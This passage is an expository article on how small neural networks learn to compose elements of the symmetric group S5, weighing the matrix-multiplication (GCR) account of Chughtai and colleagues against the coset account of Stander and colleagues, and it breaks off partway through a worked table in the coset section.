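# How small neural networks learn to compose the elements of a finite group

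## What do the networks learn, and what mathematics describes it?

In the group composition task, a neural network receives two elements of a finite group and must output their product. A finite group is a finite collection of things that combine in pairs under a few fixed rules; the ways of shuffling five cards are an example. The task is a test case for mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to infer the procedure a trained network carries out from its weights. It is suitable because the networks are small enough to run on every possible input and mathematicians already understand finite groups well.

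Even so, the published accounts disagree. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each group element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same kind of network and concluded that its neurons detect whether the product lies in certain subsets of the group, called cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then found structure that both papers had missed, but could prove it adequate for only about half of its trained models. Judging between these accounts requires understanding the network and a little group theory. The shuffles of five objects can illustrate nearly all of that theory.

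### The group S5 and its multiplication table

A permutation of five objects is a rule that sends each of the numbers 1 to 5 to one of those numbers, with no two going to the same one. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such rules, and together they make up the symmetric group S5. The product $xy$ of two permutations is the permutation that results from doing $y$ first and then $x$, so it sends $i$ to $x(y(i))$. The identity permutation $e$ moves nothing. Every permutation $g$ has an inverse $g^{-1}$ that undoes it, so $gg^{-1} = g^{-1}g = e$. Brackets make no difference, so $(gh)k = g(hk)$. Any set with an operation that has these properties is a group.

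The order of composition matters in S5. Let $x$ swap 1 and 2, and let $y$ swap 2 and 3. Then $xy$ sends 1 to 2, but $yx$ sends 1 to 3. A group is commutative if $xy$ always equals $yx$, so S5 is not commutative.

The entire dataset is the full multiplication table, which has 120 rows and 120 columns, or 14,400 entries. Each entry is one example, with the pair $(x, y)$ as the input and $xy$ as the right answer. The network receives the permutations only as labels, such as element 17 or element 86. The input doesn't show that an element shuffles five things, or which element is the identity, so a trained network must have learned any structure it contains from the pattern of the table.

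Addition modulo a number is a special case of the task. In the cyclic group C113, the elements are the numbers 0 to 112, and the "product" of $x$ and $y$ is the remainder of $x + y$ on division by 113. Each element corresponds to a rotation of a regular 113-sided polygon, and doing one rotation after another adds their angles. Nanda and other co-authors had already reverse-engineered a network trained on this group and found that it used sines and cosines. Chughtai and colleagues wanted an account that covers every finite group. They chose S5 as their main example partly because, by Cayley's theorem, every finite group has the same structure as some subgroup of a symmetric group.

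### The network

The main architecture is a simple network with one hidden layer. Each input is a one-hot vector, a list of 120 numbers with a 1 in the position of the input element and 0 everywhere else. The network has separate embeddings for the left and right inputs, since their order matters in a non-commutative group. Each embedding turns its one-hot vector into 256 numbers. A linear layer combines the resulting 512 numbers into 128 hidden values, one for each neuron, and a ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. A last linear map, the unembedding, turns the 128 results into 120 scores (logits), one for each candidate output $z$. The network's answer is the $z$ with the highest score.

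Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so one can multiply those two sets of weights together and forget the 256 dimensions in between. What remains is a short formula for the score of $z$:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = \sum_i w_u^i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[w_l^i(x) + w_r^i(y)\big]$$

The sum runs over the neurons. For neuron $i$, the left input contributes $w_l^i(x)$, the right input contributes $w_r^i(y)$, and $w_u^i(z)$ determines how much the neuron, when active, raises or lowers the score of $z$. Wu and colleagues add an output bias $w_b(z)$, a bonus or penalty for each answer regardless of the inputs.

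**Every neuron is therefore three functions on the group.** Each of $w_l^i$, $w_r^i$ and $w_u^i$ assigns one real number to each of the 120 permutations, which gives 46,080 numbers for 128 neurons. These functions and the bias make up the whole network. The accounts that follow are all claims about what the functions look like and how those of different neurons fit together.

The ReLU is the only place where $x$ and $y$ interact, so any explanation of how the network composes them has to describe the ReLU step precisely. Without the ReLU, the score of an answer $z$ would be one term that depends on $x$ and $z$ plus another that depends on $y$ and $z$. Each $z$ is the correct answer exactly once for every $x$ and exactly once for every $y$. Averaged over the whole table, the correct answers would therefore score the same as answers picked at random, and the network could not rank the right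 answer first on every pair.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers, the smallest form of the architecture behind language models. These have 512 hidden neurons and read the two elements followed by an equals sign. They trained both architectures on seven groups: C113, C118, S5, S6 (the 720 permutations of six objects), A5 (defined below) and two dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. Most of the later argument concerns the simpler network on S5.

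### How the researchers trained it

For the main S5 model, Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of the table (5,760 pairs) and tested on the other 8,640 pairs. They trained for 250,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, updating the weights once per epoch. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only where they help reduce the error.

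Counting the embeddings in full, the network has 142,336 weights, or about ten for every entry in the table, which is far more than it needs to memorise the training pairs. Chughtai and colleagues chose this size because smaller networks often failed to generalise. They also repeated the S5 experiment with hidden widths from 32 to 256, and reported that all the networks that generalised had learned the same algorithm.

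Networks trained this way show grokking. They fit the training pairs perfectly early on, but their accuracy on the held-out pairs rises only much later, often sharply. In the main S5 run, the network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 2,000, but the test loss fell only between epochs 87,000 and 120,000.

Stander and colleagues recreated this set-up, training 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 with somewhat different settings (the optimiser Adam, a learning rate of 0.01, a much smaller weight decay of 0.0002, and 25,000 epochs). Their networks grokked in roughly a tenth of the time, and they saw no significant difference in the end result. So the disagreement between the three papers probably doesn't come from training different kinds of network.

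### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, meaning that it contains the identity, the inverse of each of its members, and the product of any two of them. The permutations in S5 that leave 5 in place form a subgroup, which Stander and colleagues call $H_5$. It has 24 members and is a copy of S4, the group of permutations of four objects. S5 has 156 subgroups.

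Multiplying every member of a subgroup $H$ by one fixed element $g$ gives a coset. The left coset $gH$ consists of all products $gh$ with $h$ in $H$, and the right coset $Hg$ of all products $hg$. For $H_5$ both have plain descriptions. Every member of $gH_5$ first leaves 5 alone and then applies $g$, so the left coset is the set of all permutations that send 5 to $g(5)$. The right coset $H_5g$ is the set of all permutations that send one particular number (whichever one $g$ sends to 5) to 5. The left cosets of a subgroup never overlap and are all the same size, so here they cut S5 into five blocks of 24, according to where 5 goes. The right cosets cut it into five different blocks of 24, according to what ends up at 5. (Stander and colleagues compose permutations under a different convention, so in their worked examples these two descriptions change places.)

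Two subgroups $H$ and $K$ are conjugate if $K = gHg^{-1}$ for some element $g$ of the group. For example, $H_1$, the subgroup of permutations that leave 1 in place, is conjugate to $H_5$, the subgroup that leaves 5 in place, with $g$ the swap of 1 and 5. Conjugate subgroups of permutations differ only in how the objects are labelled. A left coset of one can also be a right coset of the other, as with the permutations that send 1 to 5, which form a left coset of $H_1$ and a right coset of $H_5$.

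A subgroup is normal if it equals all of its conjugates, or equivalently if its left and right cosets coincide. Apart from the whole group and the identity alone, the only normal subgroup of S5 is the alternating group A5. Every permutation can be written as a chain of swaps, and the chains that give a particular permutation all have even length or all have odd length. A5 consists of the 60 even permutations, and the 60 odd ones form its only other coset.

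For a normal subgroup, the cosets containing $x$ and $y$ determine the coset containing $xy$. For example, if $x$ is even and $y$ is odd, $xy$ is odd. This doesn't hold for $H_5$. If $x$ sends 5 to 1 and $y$ sends 5 to 2, then $xy$ sends 5 to $x(2)$, which could be 2, 3, 4 or 5. Parity alone only narrows the answer from 120 candidates to 60, so a network also has to use structure in the group that doesn't compose as simply.

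### Representations and characters

A representation $\rho$ of a group assigns to each element $g$ an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices: $\rho(xy) = \rho(x)\rho(y)$. Representations are natural to look for in a neural network because most of the network's computation is matrix multiplication.

The most obvious representation of S5 uses 5 × 5 permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and permute the five coordinate directions as $g$ permutes the five objects. This representation splits into two smaller ones. Every permutation matrix leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so that direction carries a one-dimensional representation in which every permutation acts as the identity. The four dimensions perpendicular to it carry the standard representation. Projecting the five coordinate directions into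 that four-dimensional space gives five evenly spaced vectors, the four-dimensional analogue of the corners of a tetrahedron, and the standard representation permutes them.

An irreducible representation, or irrep, has no smaller subspace, other than the zero vector alone, that all its matrices map into itself. The standard representation is an irrep, and so is the sign representation, which is one-dimensional and assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Every representation of a finite group breaks up into irreps, and each finite group has a finite list of them. The symmetric group $S_n$ has as many irreps as there are ways to write $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order, so $S_5$ has seven (one each for 5, 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1 and so on).

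| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Dimension squared | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial (every element gives 1) | 1 | 1 | no |
| sign | 1 | 1 | no |
| standard | 4 | 16 | yes |
| standard times sign | 4 | 16 | yes |
| first five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 25 | yes |
| second five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 25 | yes |
| six-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 | yes |
| **Total** | | **120** | |

A representation is faithful if it assigns a different matrix to each element. The standard irrep is faithful, so its matrix for $xy$ is enough to identify $xy$. The sign irrep assigns the same number to all 60 even permutations, so it cannot solve the task alone.

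The character of a representation, written $\chi(g)$, is the trace of its matrices, meaning the sum of their diagonal entries. For the 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace counts the objects that $g$ leaves in place. The standard irrep is what remains after removing one trivial dimension, so its character is that count minus one, which gives 4 for the identity, 2 for a swap, and −1 for a permutation that moves everything. The identity has the highest character here, and this holds in general. Repeating any $g$ enough times gives the identity, so every eigenvalue of $\rho(g)$ is a complex number of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of $d$ such numbers, where $d$ is the dimension, so for a real representation it is at most $d$, and it reaches $d$ only when $\rho(g)$ is the identity matrix. If $\rho$ is faithful, that happens only at $g = e$. The character of a faithful representation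 can therefore be used to test whether an element is the identity. Since $xyz^{-1} = e$ exactly when $z = xy$, it is reasonable to suspect that a network uses this test.

### The Fourier transform on a group

An irrep of dimension $d$ has $d^2$ matrix entries, and each entry is itself a function on the group: put in $g$, read off the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of $\rho(g)$. The seven irreps of S5 supply 120 such functions between them. A function on S5 is just a list of 120 numbers, so the space of all of them has 120 dimensions, and a theorem of Schur's says that the 120 matrix-entry functions are mutually perpendicular (for a suitable choice of coordinates within each irrep). They therefore form a basis. Any function on S5 is a weighted sum of irrep matrix entries in exactly one way, and the Fourier transform on the group is the procedure for finding the weights. For a function $f$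 and an irrep $\rho$ it gives a matrix,

$$\hat{f}(\rho) = \sum_g f(g)\,\rho(g),$$

and the inverse formula rebuilds the function from these matrices, where $|G|$ is the size of the group and $d_\rho$ the dimension of $\rho$:

$$f(g) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_\rho d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big[\hat{f}(\rho)\,\rho(g^{-1})\big]$$

For C113 this is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. Over the real numbers, the irreps of C113 are the trivial one and 56 two-dimensional ones, in which the element $g$ acts as a rotation by $2\pi kg/113$ for a frequency $k$ between 1 and 56. The entries of each rotation matrix are a cosine and a sine (up to sign), so the irreps give 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 basis functions. The sines and cosines in the modular addition network are entries of these matrices.

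Functions differ in how many irreps they need in this basis. The function that counts the objects a permutation leaves in place equals 1 plus the standard character, so it needs only the trivial and standard irreps. The function that is 1 at the identity and 0 elsewhere needs all seven. The variance of a list of 120 random numbers is also spread over all seven, on average in proportion to their squared dimensions, with about 13% on the standard irrep, 30% on the six-dimensional one and under 1% on the sign. Chughtai and colleagues saw this spread in their embeddings before training.

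After training, each of a neuron's three functions is, to a good approximation, a combination of the matrix entries of a single irrep. Wu and colleagues call such functions irrep-sparse. A function $f$ is irrep-sparse if there is an irrep $\rho$ and a fixed matrix $A$ with $f(g) = \mathrm{tr}(\rho(g)A)$ for every $g$. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, the 16 entries of $A$ determine all 120 values of $f$. None of the three papers disputes this concentration on single irreps. But it describes each function separately, before the ReLU combines anything, so it is compatible with more than one explanation of how the network computes $xy$.

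### The universality hypothesis

Chughtai and colleagues took up the task to test the universality hypothesis, which says that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents internally, though Chughtai and colleagues concede that a satisfying definition is hard to give. A circuit is a part of the network that computes with such features.

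They distinguish two forms of universality. Under weak universality, trained networks share one family of solutions, but which members a given network uses may be more or less arbitrary. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways learn the same specific features and circuits. For example, take irreps as the features and suppose fifty networks are trained on S5, differing only in their random starting weights. Under strong universality they should all learn the same irreps, whereas under weak universality each may learn a different selection of the six non-trivial ones.

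Much interpretability research dissects one small model, hoping to learn about the large models people use, and the universality hypothesis bears on whether that hope is reasonable. Researchers had found some evidence for the hypothesis in the similar curve-detecting neurons of several image models. If the strong form held, the findings from one carefully studied network could apply to the rest. If only the weak form holds, researchers need to study many networks before they know the range of solutions, though they might still end up with something like a periodic table of features. If universality fails altogether, Chughtai and colleagues argue, the field should spend less effort on toy models and more on automated tools for the models people use.

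Group composition is a good test of universality because each new group is a new task of the same kind, and because the complete list of irreps that networks could use is known in advance. On this task, Chughtai and colleagues reported evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong form. But their conclusion depends on irreps being the right units to count. If the networks work with cosets instead, two networks that differ in their irreps could still be doing the same thing, so the question of mechanism has to be settled first.

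## Do the networks multiply representation matrices?

Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the networks literally multiply representation matrices. In the abstract of *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*, another version of the paper, they describe the networks as "converting group composition to matrix multiplication". This procedure does solve the task, and for the sign irrep one can trace it neuron by neuron. For larger irreps, there is good evidence about what the hidden layer contains, but much weaker evidence about how the ReLUs produce it.

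### The GCR algorithm and why it works

Chughtai and colleagues named the procedure group composition via representations, or GCR. It starts from a real representation $\rho$ of dimension $d$ and has three steps:

1. Turn the two inputs into the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply the matrices. Because $\rho$ respects multiplication, the result is $\rho(xy)$.
3. Give each candidate $z$ the score $\chi(xyz^{-1})$, which is the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$.

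Steps 1 and 3 are easy for a neural network. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a weight matrix picks out one column of that matrix, so an embedding can hold the $d^2$ entries of $\rho(x)$ for every $x$, like a lookup table. The trace in step 3 is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{tr}\big[\rho(xy)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big] = \sum_{i,j} \rho(xy)_{ij}\,\rho(z^{-1})_{ji}$$

The entries of $\rho(z^{-1})$ don't depend on the inputs, so the unembedding can store them as fixed weights. Scoring is then linear in the entries of $\rho(xy)$. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, so if the network performs this step, the ReLUs have to do the multiplication.

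The right answer, $z = xy$, always gets the top score. It makes $xyz^{-1}$ the identity element, so it scores exactly $d$. As explained earlier, a real character is at most $d$ and reaches $d$ only where the matrix is the identity. (Some power of $\rho(g)$ is the identity matrix, so $\rho(g)$ is diagonalisable, and a diagonalisable matrix whose eigenvalues are all 1 is the identity.) If $\rho$ is faithful, every other candidate therefore scores less than $d$.

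If $\rho$ isn't faithful, as with the sign irrep, several values of $z$ tie for the highest score. But a network can run the procedure on several irreps at once and add the scores with positive weights. Every term is largest when $z = xy$, so the total is too, and one faithful irrep among them is enough to break the ties.

### Modular addition as a special case

In the cyclic group C113, each non-trivial irrep has a frequency $k$, and its matrix for $x$ is a rotation by the angle $\omega_k x$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$. Multiplying the rotation matrices for $x$ and $y$ gives a rotation by $\omega_k(x+y)$. Written out entry by entry, this is the familiar pair of addition formulas, such as

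$$\cos(\omega_k(x+y)) = \cos(\omega_k x)\cos(\omega_k y) - \sin(\omega_k x)\sin(\omega_k y)$$

The trace of a rotation by an angle $\theta$ is $2\cos\theta$. So step 3 gives $z$ the score

$$\chi(xyz^{-1}) = 2\cos(\omega_k(x+y-z))$$

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the formula that Nanda and other co-authors already reported for modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They described a network that stores sines and cosines of both inputs, combines them with the angle addition formulas, and sums the resulting cosine waves over several frequencies.

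The cyclic case also shows why a network might use more irreps than it needs. Since 113 is prime, each of these irreps is faithful, so a single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score. But the right answer scores 2, only slightly more than the two closest wrong answers, which score $2\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 1.997. Another frequency has its highest-scoring wrong answers at other values of $z$, so adding the scores widens the gap.

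### A worked example in S5

The character of the standard irrep of S5 is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The permutation $xyz^{-1}$ first undoes $z$ and then applies $xy$, so it leaves $z(i)$ in place exactly when $xy$ and $z$ send $i$ to the same position. For this irrep, the score of $z$ is therefore the number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same position, minus 1.

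In the earlier example, $x$ swaps 1 and 2 and $y$ swaps 2 and 3. Their product sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and leaves 4 and 5 alone. The right answer agrees with this on all five objects and scores 4. The candidate $z = x$ also sends 1 to 2 and leaves 4 and 5 alone, but it gets 2 and 3 wrong, so it scores 2. No wrong answer can score higher, because two permutations that agree on four objects must agree on the fifth.

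Adding the sign character gives a bonus of 1 to candidates with the same parity as $xy$ and a penalty of 1 to the rest. The totals depend only on what kind of permutation $xyz^{-1}$ is, and they are the same for every input pair:

| $xyz^{-1}$ | Number of candidates $z$ | Standard character | Sign character | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (right answer) | 1 | 4 | +1 | **5** |
| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
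| cycle of three | 20 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| cycle of five | 24 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the standard irrep alone, the correct answer scores 4 and its closest rivals score 2. Adding the sign character raises the correct answer's score to 5, while the highest rival score is still 2. The ten closest rivals under the standard irrep all have the wrong parity, so the sign character lowers their scores.

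### How ReLUs multiply two signs

The sign irrep has 1 × 1 matrices, so step 2 only has to multiply two numbers that are each +1 or −1. Call them $s$ for the sign of $x$ and $t$ for the sign of $y$. Two neurons are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t-s) = |s-t| = 1 - st$$

If the signs are equal, both neurons are off and $1 - st$ is 0. If they differ, one neuron outputs 2 and the other is off, and $1 - st$ is also 2. The identity is exact and turns a sum of two inputs into their product, but it depends on the inputs being ±1. For $s = t = 1/2$, the left side is 0 but $1 - st$ is 3/4. Chughtai and colleagues say that the neurons are essentially computing an exclusive-or, not multiplying arbitrary numbers.

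To score a candidate $z$, the network needs $\mathrm{sgn}(z)\,st$, where $\mathrm{sgn}(z)$ is the sign of $z$. The two neurons have output weights of $-\mathrm{sgn}(z)$, so together they contribute $\mathrm{sgn}(z)\,st - \mathrm{sgn}(z)$. Whatever the inputs, the second term raises the scores of odd candidates and lowers those of even ones. Wu and colleagues found that the output bias in their networks removes this term.

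The networks in the 2023 paper have no such bias, but a second pair of neurons can do the same job. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t) = |s+t| = 1 + st$, subtracting one pair from the other cancels the constant:

$$|s+t| - |s-t| = 2st$$

Chughtai and colleagues found this arrangement in the main S5 model by reading the weights. It uses seven neurons. Two compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)$, two compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)$, two compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$ and one computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)$, each times a positive constant. The unembedding weights are proportional to $\mathrm{sgn}(z)$ for the first four neurons and to $-\mathrm{sgn}(z)$ for the other three, which supplies the subtraction. The single $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)$ neuron has its own constant and appears to be used in two multiplications at once. In other runs they often found exactly four sign neurons, the minimum for this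 scheme.

Nobody disputes this part of the account. Stander and colleagues, who reject GCR as a general explanation, found at least two sign neurons in every network they trained and describe them the same way. So the networks do multiply representation matrices when the matrices are 1 × 1. It remains open whether they also do so for higher-dimensional irreps, which they need to identify $xy$.

### The scores of the main S5 model

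GCR predicts that a network's scores are a weighted sum of characters, and one can check that without looking inside the network. The main S5 model gives 120 scores for each of 14,400 input pairs. Chughtai and colleagues subtracted the average score for each pair, since only differences between scores affect the answer, and treated the resulting 1,728,000 numbers as one vector. They computed its correlation with the characters $\chi(xyz^{-1})$ of each irrep, which they call the logit similarity. The similarity was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for all the others.

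The characters of different irreps are perpendicular, so the squares of these correlations add up, and together the two characters explain 84.8% of the variance of the scores. The two character vectors also have the same length, so the correlations give their relative weights directly, and the standard character's weight is about 1.5 times the sign's.

Just two fitted numbers account for 85% of the variance in 1.7 million scores. The remaining 15% doesn't seem useful, since the test loss fell by 70% when Chughtai and colleagues replaced the scores with the best combination of the two characters.

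But this only tests the network's outputs. A network could work out where $xy$ sends each of the five objects and give $z$ one point for each object it sends to the same place. Its scores would be the standard character plus 1, and its logit similarity would be perfect, even though it never multiplied two matrices. More generally, any scoring rule that gives the same score to all candidates within each row of the table above is a weighted sum of characters, however the network computes it. So the result rules out many mechanisms that would produce different scores, but it can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same scores.

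The 84.8% is also a favourable case. In three more S5 networks of the same design, the characters of the irreps they had learned explained only 39%, 59% and 60% of the variance, although these networks also solved the task. Chughtai and colleagues don't count this against GCR, because they argue that ReLUs can only approximate the product of two matrices, which adds other terms to the scores. That may well be right, but it relies on the matrix multiplication step, which they haven't explained.

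### The embeddings

Turning to the weights, Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of each embedding lies in the space spanned by the matrix entries of each irrep. (They multiplied the embeddings by the linear layer first, as in the formula for the network given earlier.)

| Share of variance | Left embedding | Right embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 6.95% | 6.95% | 9.58% |
| standard | 93.0% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
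| everything else | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.96% |

The embeddings have rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 dimensions from the entries of the standard matrices and one from the sign. The unembedding, which could also have had rank 120, has a rank close to 17. The same two irreps appear in all three matrices, as GCR requires.

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are memorised lookup tables for $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$. This is correct in the sense that a linear map can recover all 16 entries of the standard matrix of $x$ from the left embedding. But an embedding that stored other functions could pass the same test. For example, the function that is 1 if $x$ sends 5 to 1 and 0 otherwise is, after subtracting its average of 1/5, a linear combination of entries of the standard matrix. A network whose neurons responded to functions of this kind would therefore also pass. The test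 identifies the 16-dimensional space that the weights lie in, but not which functions in that space the neurons use. Stander and colleagues later looked for such lookup tables in their own networks and found one only for the sign representation.

### The hidden neurons

Of the main model's 128 hidden neurons, 119 take both inputs from the standard irrep, 7 take both from the sign irrep, and 2 never switch on. This sorting fits GCR, which treats each irrep as a separate circuit, but it may be a more general result of training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent, each neuron specialises in a single non-trivial irrep. If training generally produces this sorting, the same clusters should appear whatever the ReLUs do with their inputs.

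For the multiplication itself, one has to look at the neurons' outputs. A neuron's output is a function of the pair $(x, y)$, in other words a list of 14,400 numbers. Chughtai and colleagues split this list into a part that is a combination of the entries of $\rho(x)$, a part made from the entries of $\rho(y)$, a part made from the entries of $\rho(xy)$, and a remainder:

| Neurons | $\rho(x)$ | $\rho(y)$ | $\rho(xy)$ | Remainder |
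|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign (7) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.00% |
| standard (119) | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The sign row matches the exact circuit's prediction. For inputs of ±1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)$ equals $(1 + s + t + st)/2$. The three non-constant terms have equal coefficients, so each accounts for a third of the variance. The other three types of sign neuron differ only in the signs of these terms.

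There is no comparable prediction for the standard row. Only 11.3% of the variance is in the product that, according to GCR, the neurons compute, and more than three quarters comes from the inputs passing through. This is a weak objection to GCR, since even the sign neurons, which multiply exactly, have two thirds of their variance in leftover inputs. The remaining 12.1% is harder to reconcile with GCR. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that it is a side effect of multiplying with a single layer of ReLUs, and they showed that removing it does not harm performance.

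They also recovered the matrices themselves by projecting the neurons' outputs onto the $\rho(xy)$ part and changing coordinates. The result matched the standard matrices of $xy$ with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. This mainly shows that all 16 entries of $\rho(xy)$ are represented, because the projection leaves only combinations of those entries, and a change of coordinates can always turn the combinations back into the entries if all 16 are represented. For irreps that the network had not learned, the same procedure recovered nothing.

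The last layer is consistent with GCR. When the standard neurons and the scores are both written in matrix coordinates, the map between them is sparse, with equal nonzero weights that pair each entry $\rho(xy)_{ij}$ with $\rho(z^{-1})_{ji}$, as in the trace formula from step 3. The output weights of the standard neurons lie 93.4% in the standard irrep's space, and those of the sign neurons lie 99.9% in the sign irrep's space. This is direct evidence for the scoring step, but it assumes that the network has already computed $\rho(xy)$.

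### What the ablations add

Correlations alone can't show that a network relies on a component, so Chughtai and colleagues also ran ablations, deleting parts of the computation and measuring the effect on the loss. The intact network has a loss of $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$, which means it is nearly certain of the right answer. Guessing evenly among 120 candidates gives a loss of $\ln 120$, or about 4.79.

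| Change to the main S5 model | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| **Hidden neurons** | |
| remove the standard $\rho(xy)$ part | 7.55 |
| remove the sign $\rho(xy)$ part | 0.0009 |
| remove the $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ parts or the remainder | no change |
| replace the neurons with exact entries of $\rho(xy)$ | $7.00 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| **Unembedding** | |
| keep only the 17 directions of the two irreps | 12% lower |
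| keep only what lies outside them | 4.80 |
| **Scores** | |
| remove the sign character | 0.0006 |
| remove the standard character | 7.23 |
| remove both | 7.60 |

The network's performance depends almost entirely on the 11.3% of variance in $\rho(xy)$. Removing this component makes the network do worse than guessing, while it does as well as before if the other 88.7% is removed. So a component's size is a poor guide to its importance here. The sign representation contributes much less, as expected, since it only distinguishes odd permutations from even ones. But removing its character from the scores still raises the loss about 250-fold.

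One natural interpretation of the jump to 7.55 in the ablations is that the network computes $\rho(xy)$ by matrix multiplication and then uses it.

 

But the scores are a linear function of the neurons' outputs. If the scores contain the standard character for every $z$, the neurons' outputs must already contain all 16 entries of $\rho(xy)$, because the unembedding cannot create them. Deleting those entries from the neurons then deletes the standard character from the scores. The experiment that gave 7.55 is therefore nearly the same as the one that gave 7.23, and the two sign experiments (0.0009 and 0.0006) match for the same reason. Any network with these scores would respond this way to the deletions, including the imaginary one that counts agreements.

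The ablations establish that the network's accuracy depends on a 17-dimensional part of its hidden layer, and that the rest of the layer is not needed. This finding is substantial and holds whichever mechanism the network uses. But all of these interventions act on or after the output of the ReLUs, so none of them tests how the ReLUs turn $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ into $\rho(xy)$.

### How could ReLUs multiply larger matrices?

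On this step the 2023 paper has only a short appendix. After working through the sign circuit, Chughtai and colleagues write that interpreting the multiplication is challenging in general, and that they expect the higher-dimensional case to work similarly. They then offer a formula. In suitable coordinates, most of their representation matrices have only the entries 0, 1 and −1, and for two such numbers $p$ and $q$,

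$$pq = \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-p-q-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(p-q-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-p+q-1)$$

The formula is correct. For $p = q = 1$, the first term is 1 and the others are 0, and if either number is 0, all four terms are 0. So ReLUs can in principle multiply matrices of this kind, but the main S5 model is unlikely to do it this way.

One problem is the −1 inside each ReLU. The network's linear layer has no bias, so the constant would have to come from the embeddings. A constant function on the group belongs to the trivial irrep, and the embeddings contain essentially nothing outside the standard and sign irreps. Chughtai and colleagues tried adding a bias and found it made little difference to their results, although they speculate that it might help a network multiply.

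The number of neurons is also a problem. The product of two 4 × 4 matrices has 16 entries, each a sum of four products, so computing it takes 64 multiplications. At four neurons each, that requires 256 neurons, but the model has only 119 standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues don't think the network multiplies entry by entry, and they suggest an efficient method such as Strassen's, which saves multiplications by first adding entries together. For 4 × 4 matrices, Strassen's method needs 49 multiplications, which would still take 196 neurons. The formula also works only for the values 0, 1 and −1, and the sums can fall outside them. A cleverer scheme might multiply the matrices with 119 ReLUs, but nobody has shown one in the weights. According to the same appendix, neurons that squared their input would make exact multiplication much easier, but these networks don't have them.

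Wu and colleagues' main criticism of the paper is that it leaves the ReLU computations as a black box. Stander and colleagues go further and report finding no evidence of matrix multiplication in their own networks beyond the sign irrep. A ReLU acts on one neuron at a time, so explaining the computation requires knowing which combination of the 16 matrix entries each standard neuron receives. The 2023 tests don't determine this, because they work with the whole 16-dimensional space at once.

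## Do the networks track cosets instead?

Stander and colleagues, who first posted the coset account in December 2023, propose specifically what goes into each ReLU, which GCR leaves unspecified. They argue that each neuron detects whether the product $xy$ lies in one particular coset, and that the unembedding then combines many of these detections until only one permutation fits them all. In their worked example, a neuron's inputs are small whole numbers, so readers can check every case by hand.

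### One neuron, 25 cases

The example neuron detects whether $xy$ sends 5 to 1. (In Stander and colleagues' convention, this reads as sending 1 to 5.) The product applies $y$ first, so 5 goes to $y(5)$ and from there to $x(y(5))$. It ends up at 1 exactly when $y$ sends 5 to the same object that $x$ sends to 1. So the neuron only has to compare two numbers between 1 and 5:

- the object that $x$ sends to 1, which is the same for every member of a right coset of $H_1$
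- the object to which $y$ sends 5, which is the same for every member of a left coset of $H_5$

A neuron can compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other. In the example, the left input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether $x$ sends 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to 1. The right input contributes the opposite values, −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where $y$ sends 5. The neuron adds the two contributions:

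| | $y$: 5→1 (−4) | $y$: 5→2 (−2) | $y$: 5→3 (0) | $y$: 5→4 (+2) | $y$: 5→5 (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$: 1→1 (+4) | **0** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| $x$: 2→1 (+2) | −2 | **0** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| $x$: 3→1 (0) | −4 | −2 | **0** | 2 | 4 |
| $x$: 4→1 (−2) | −6 | −4 | −2 | **0** | 2 |
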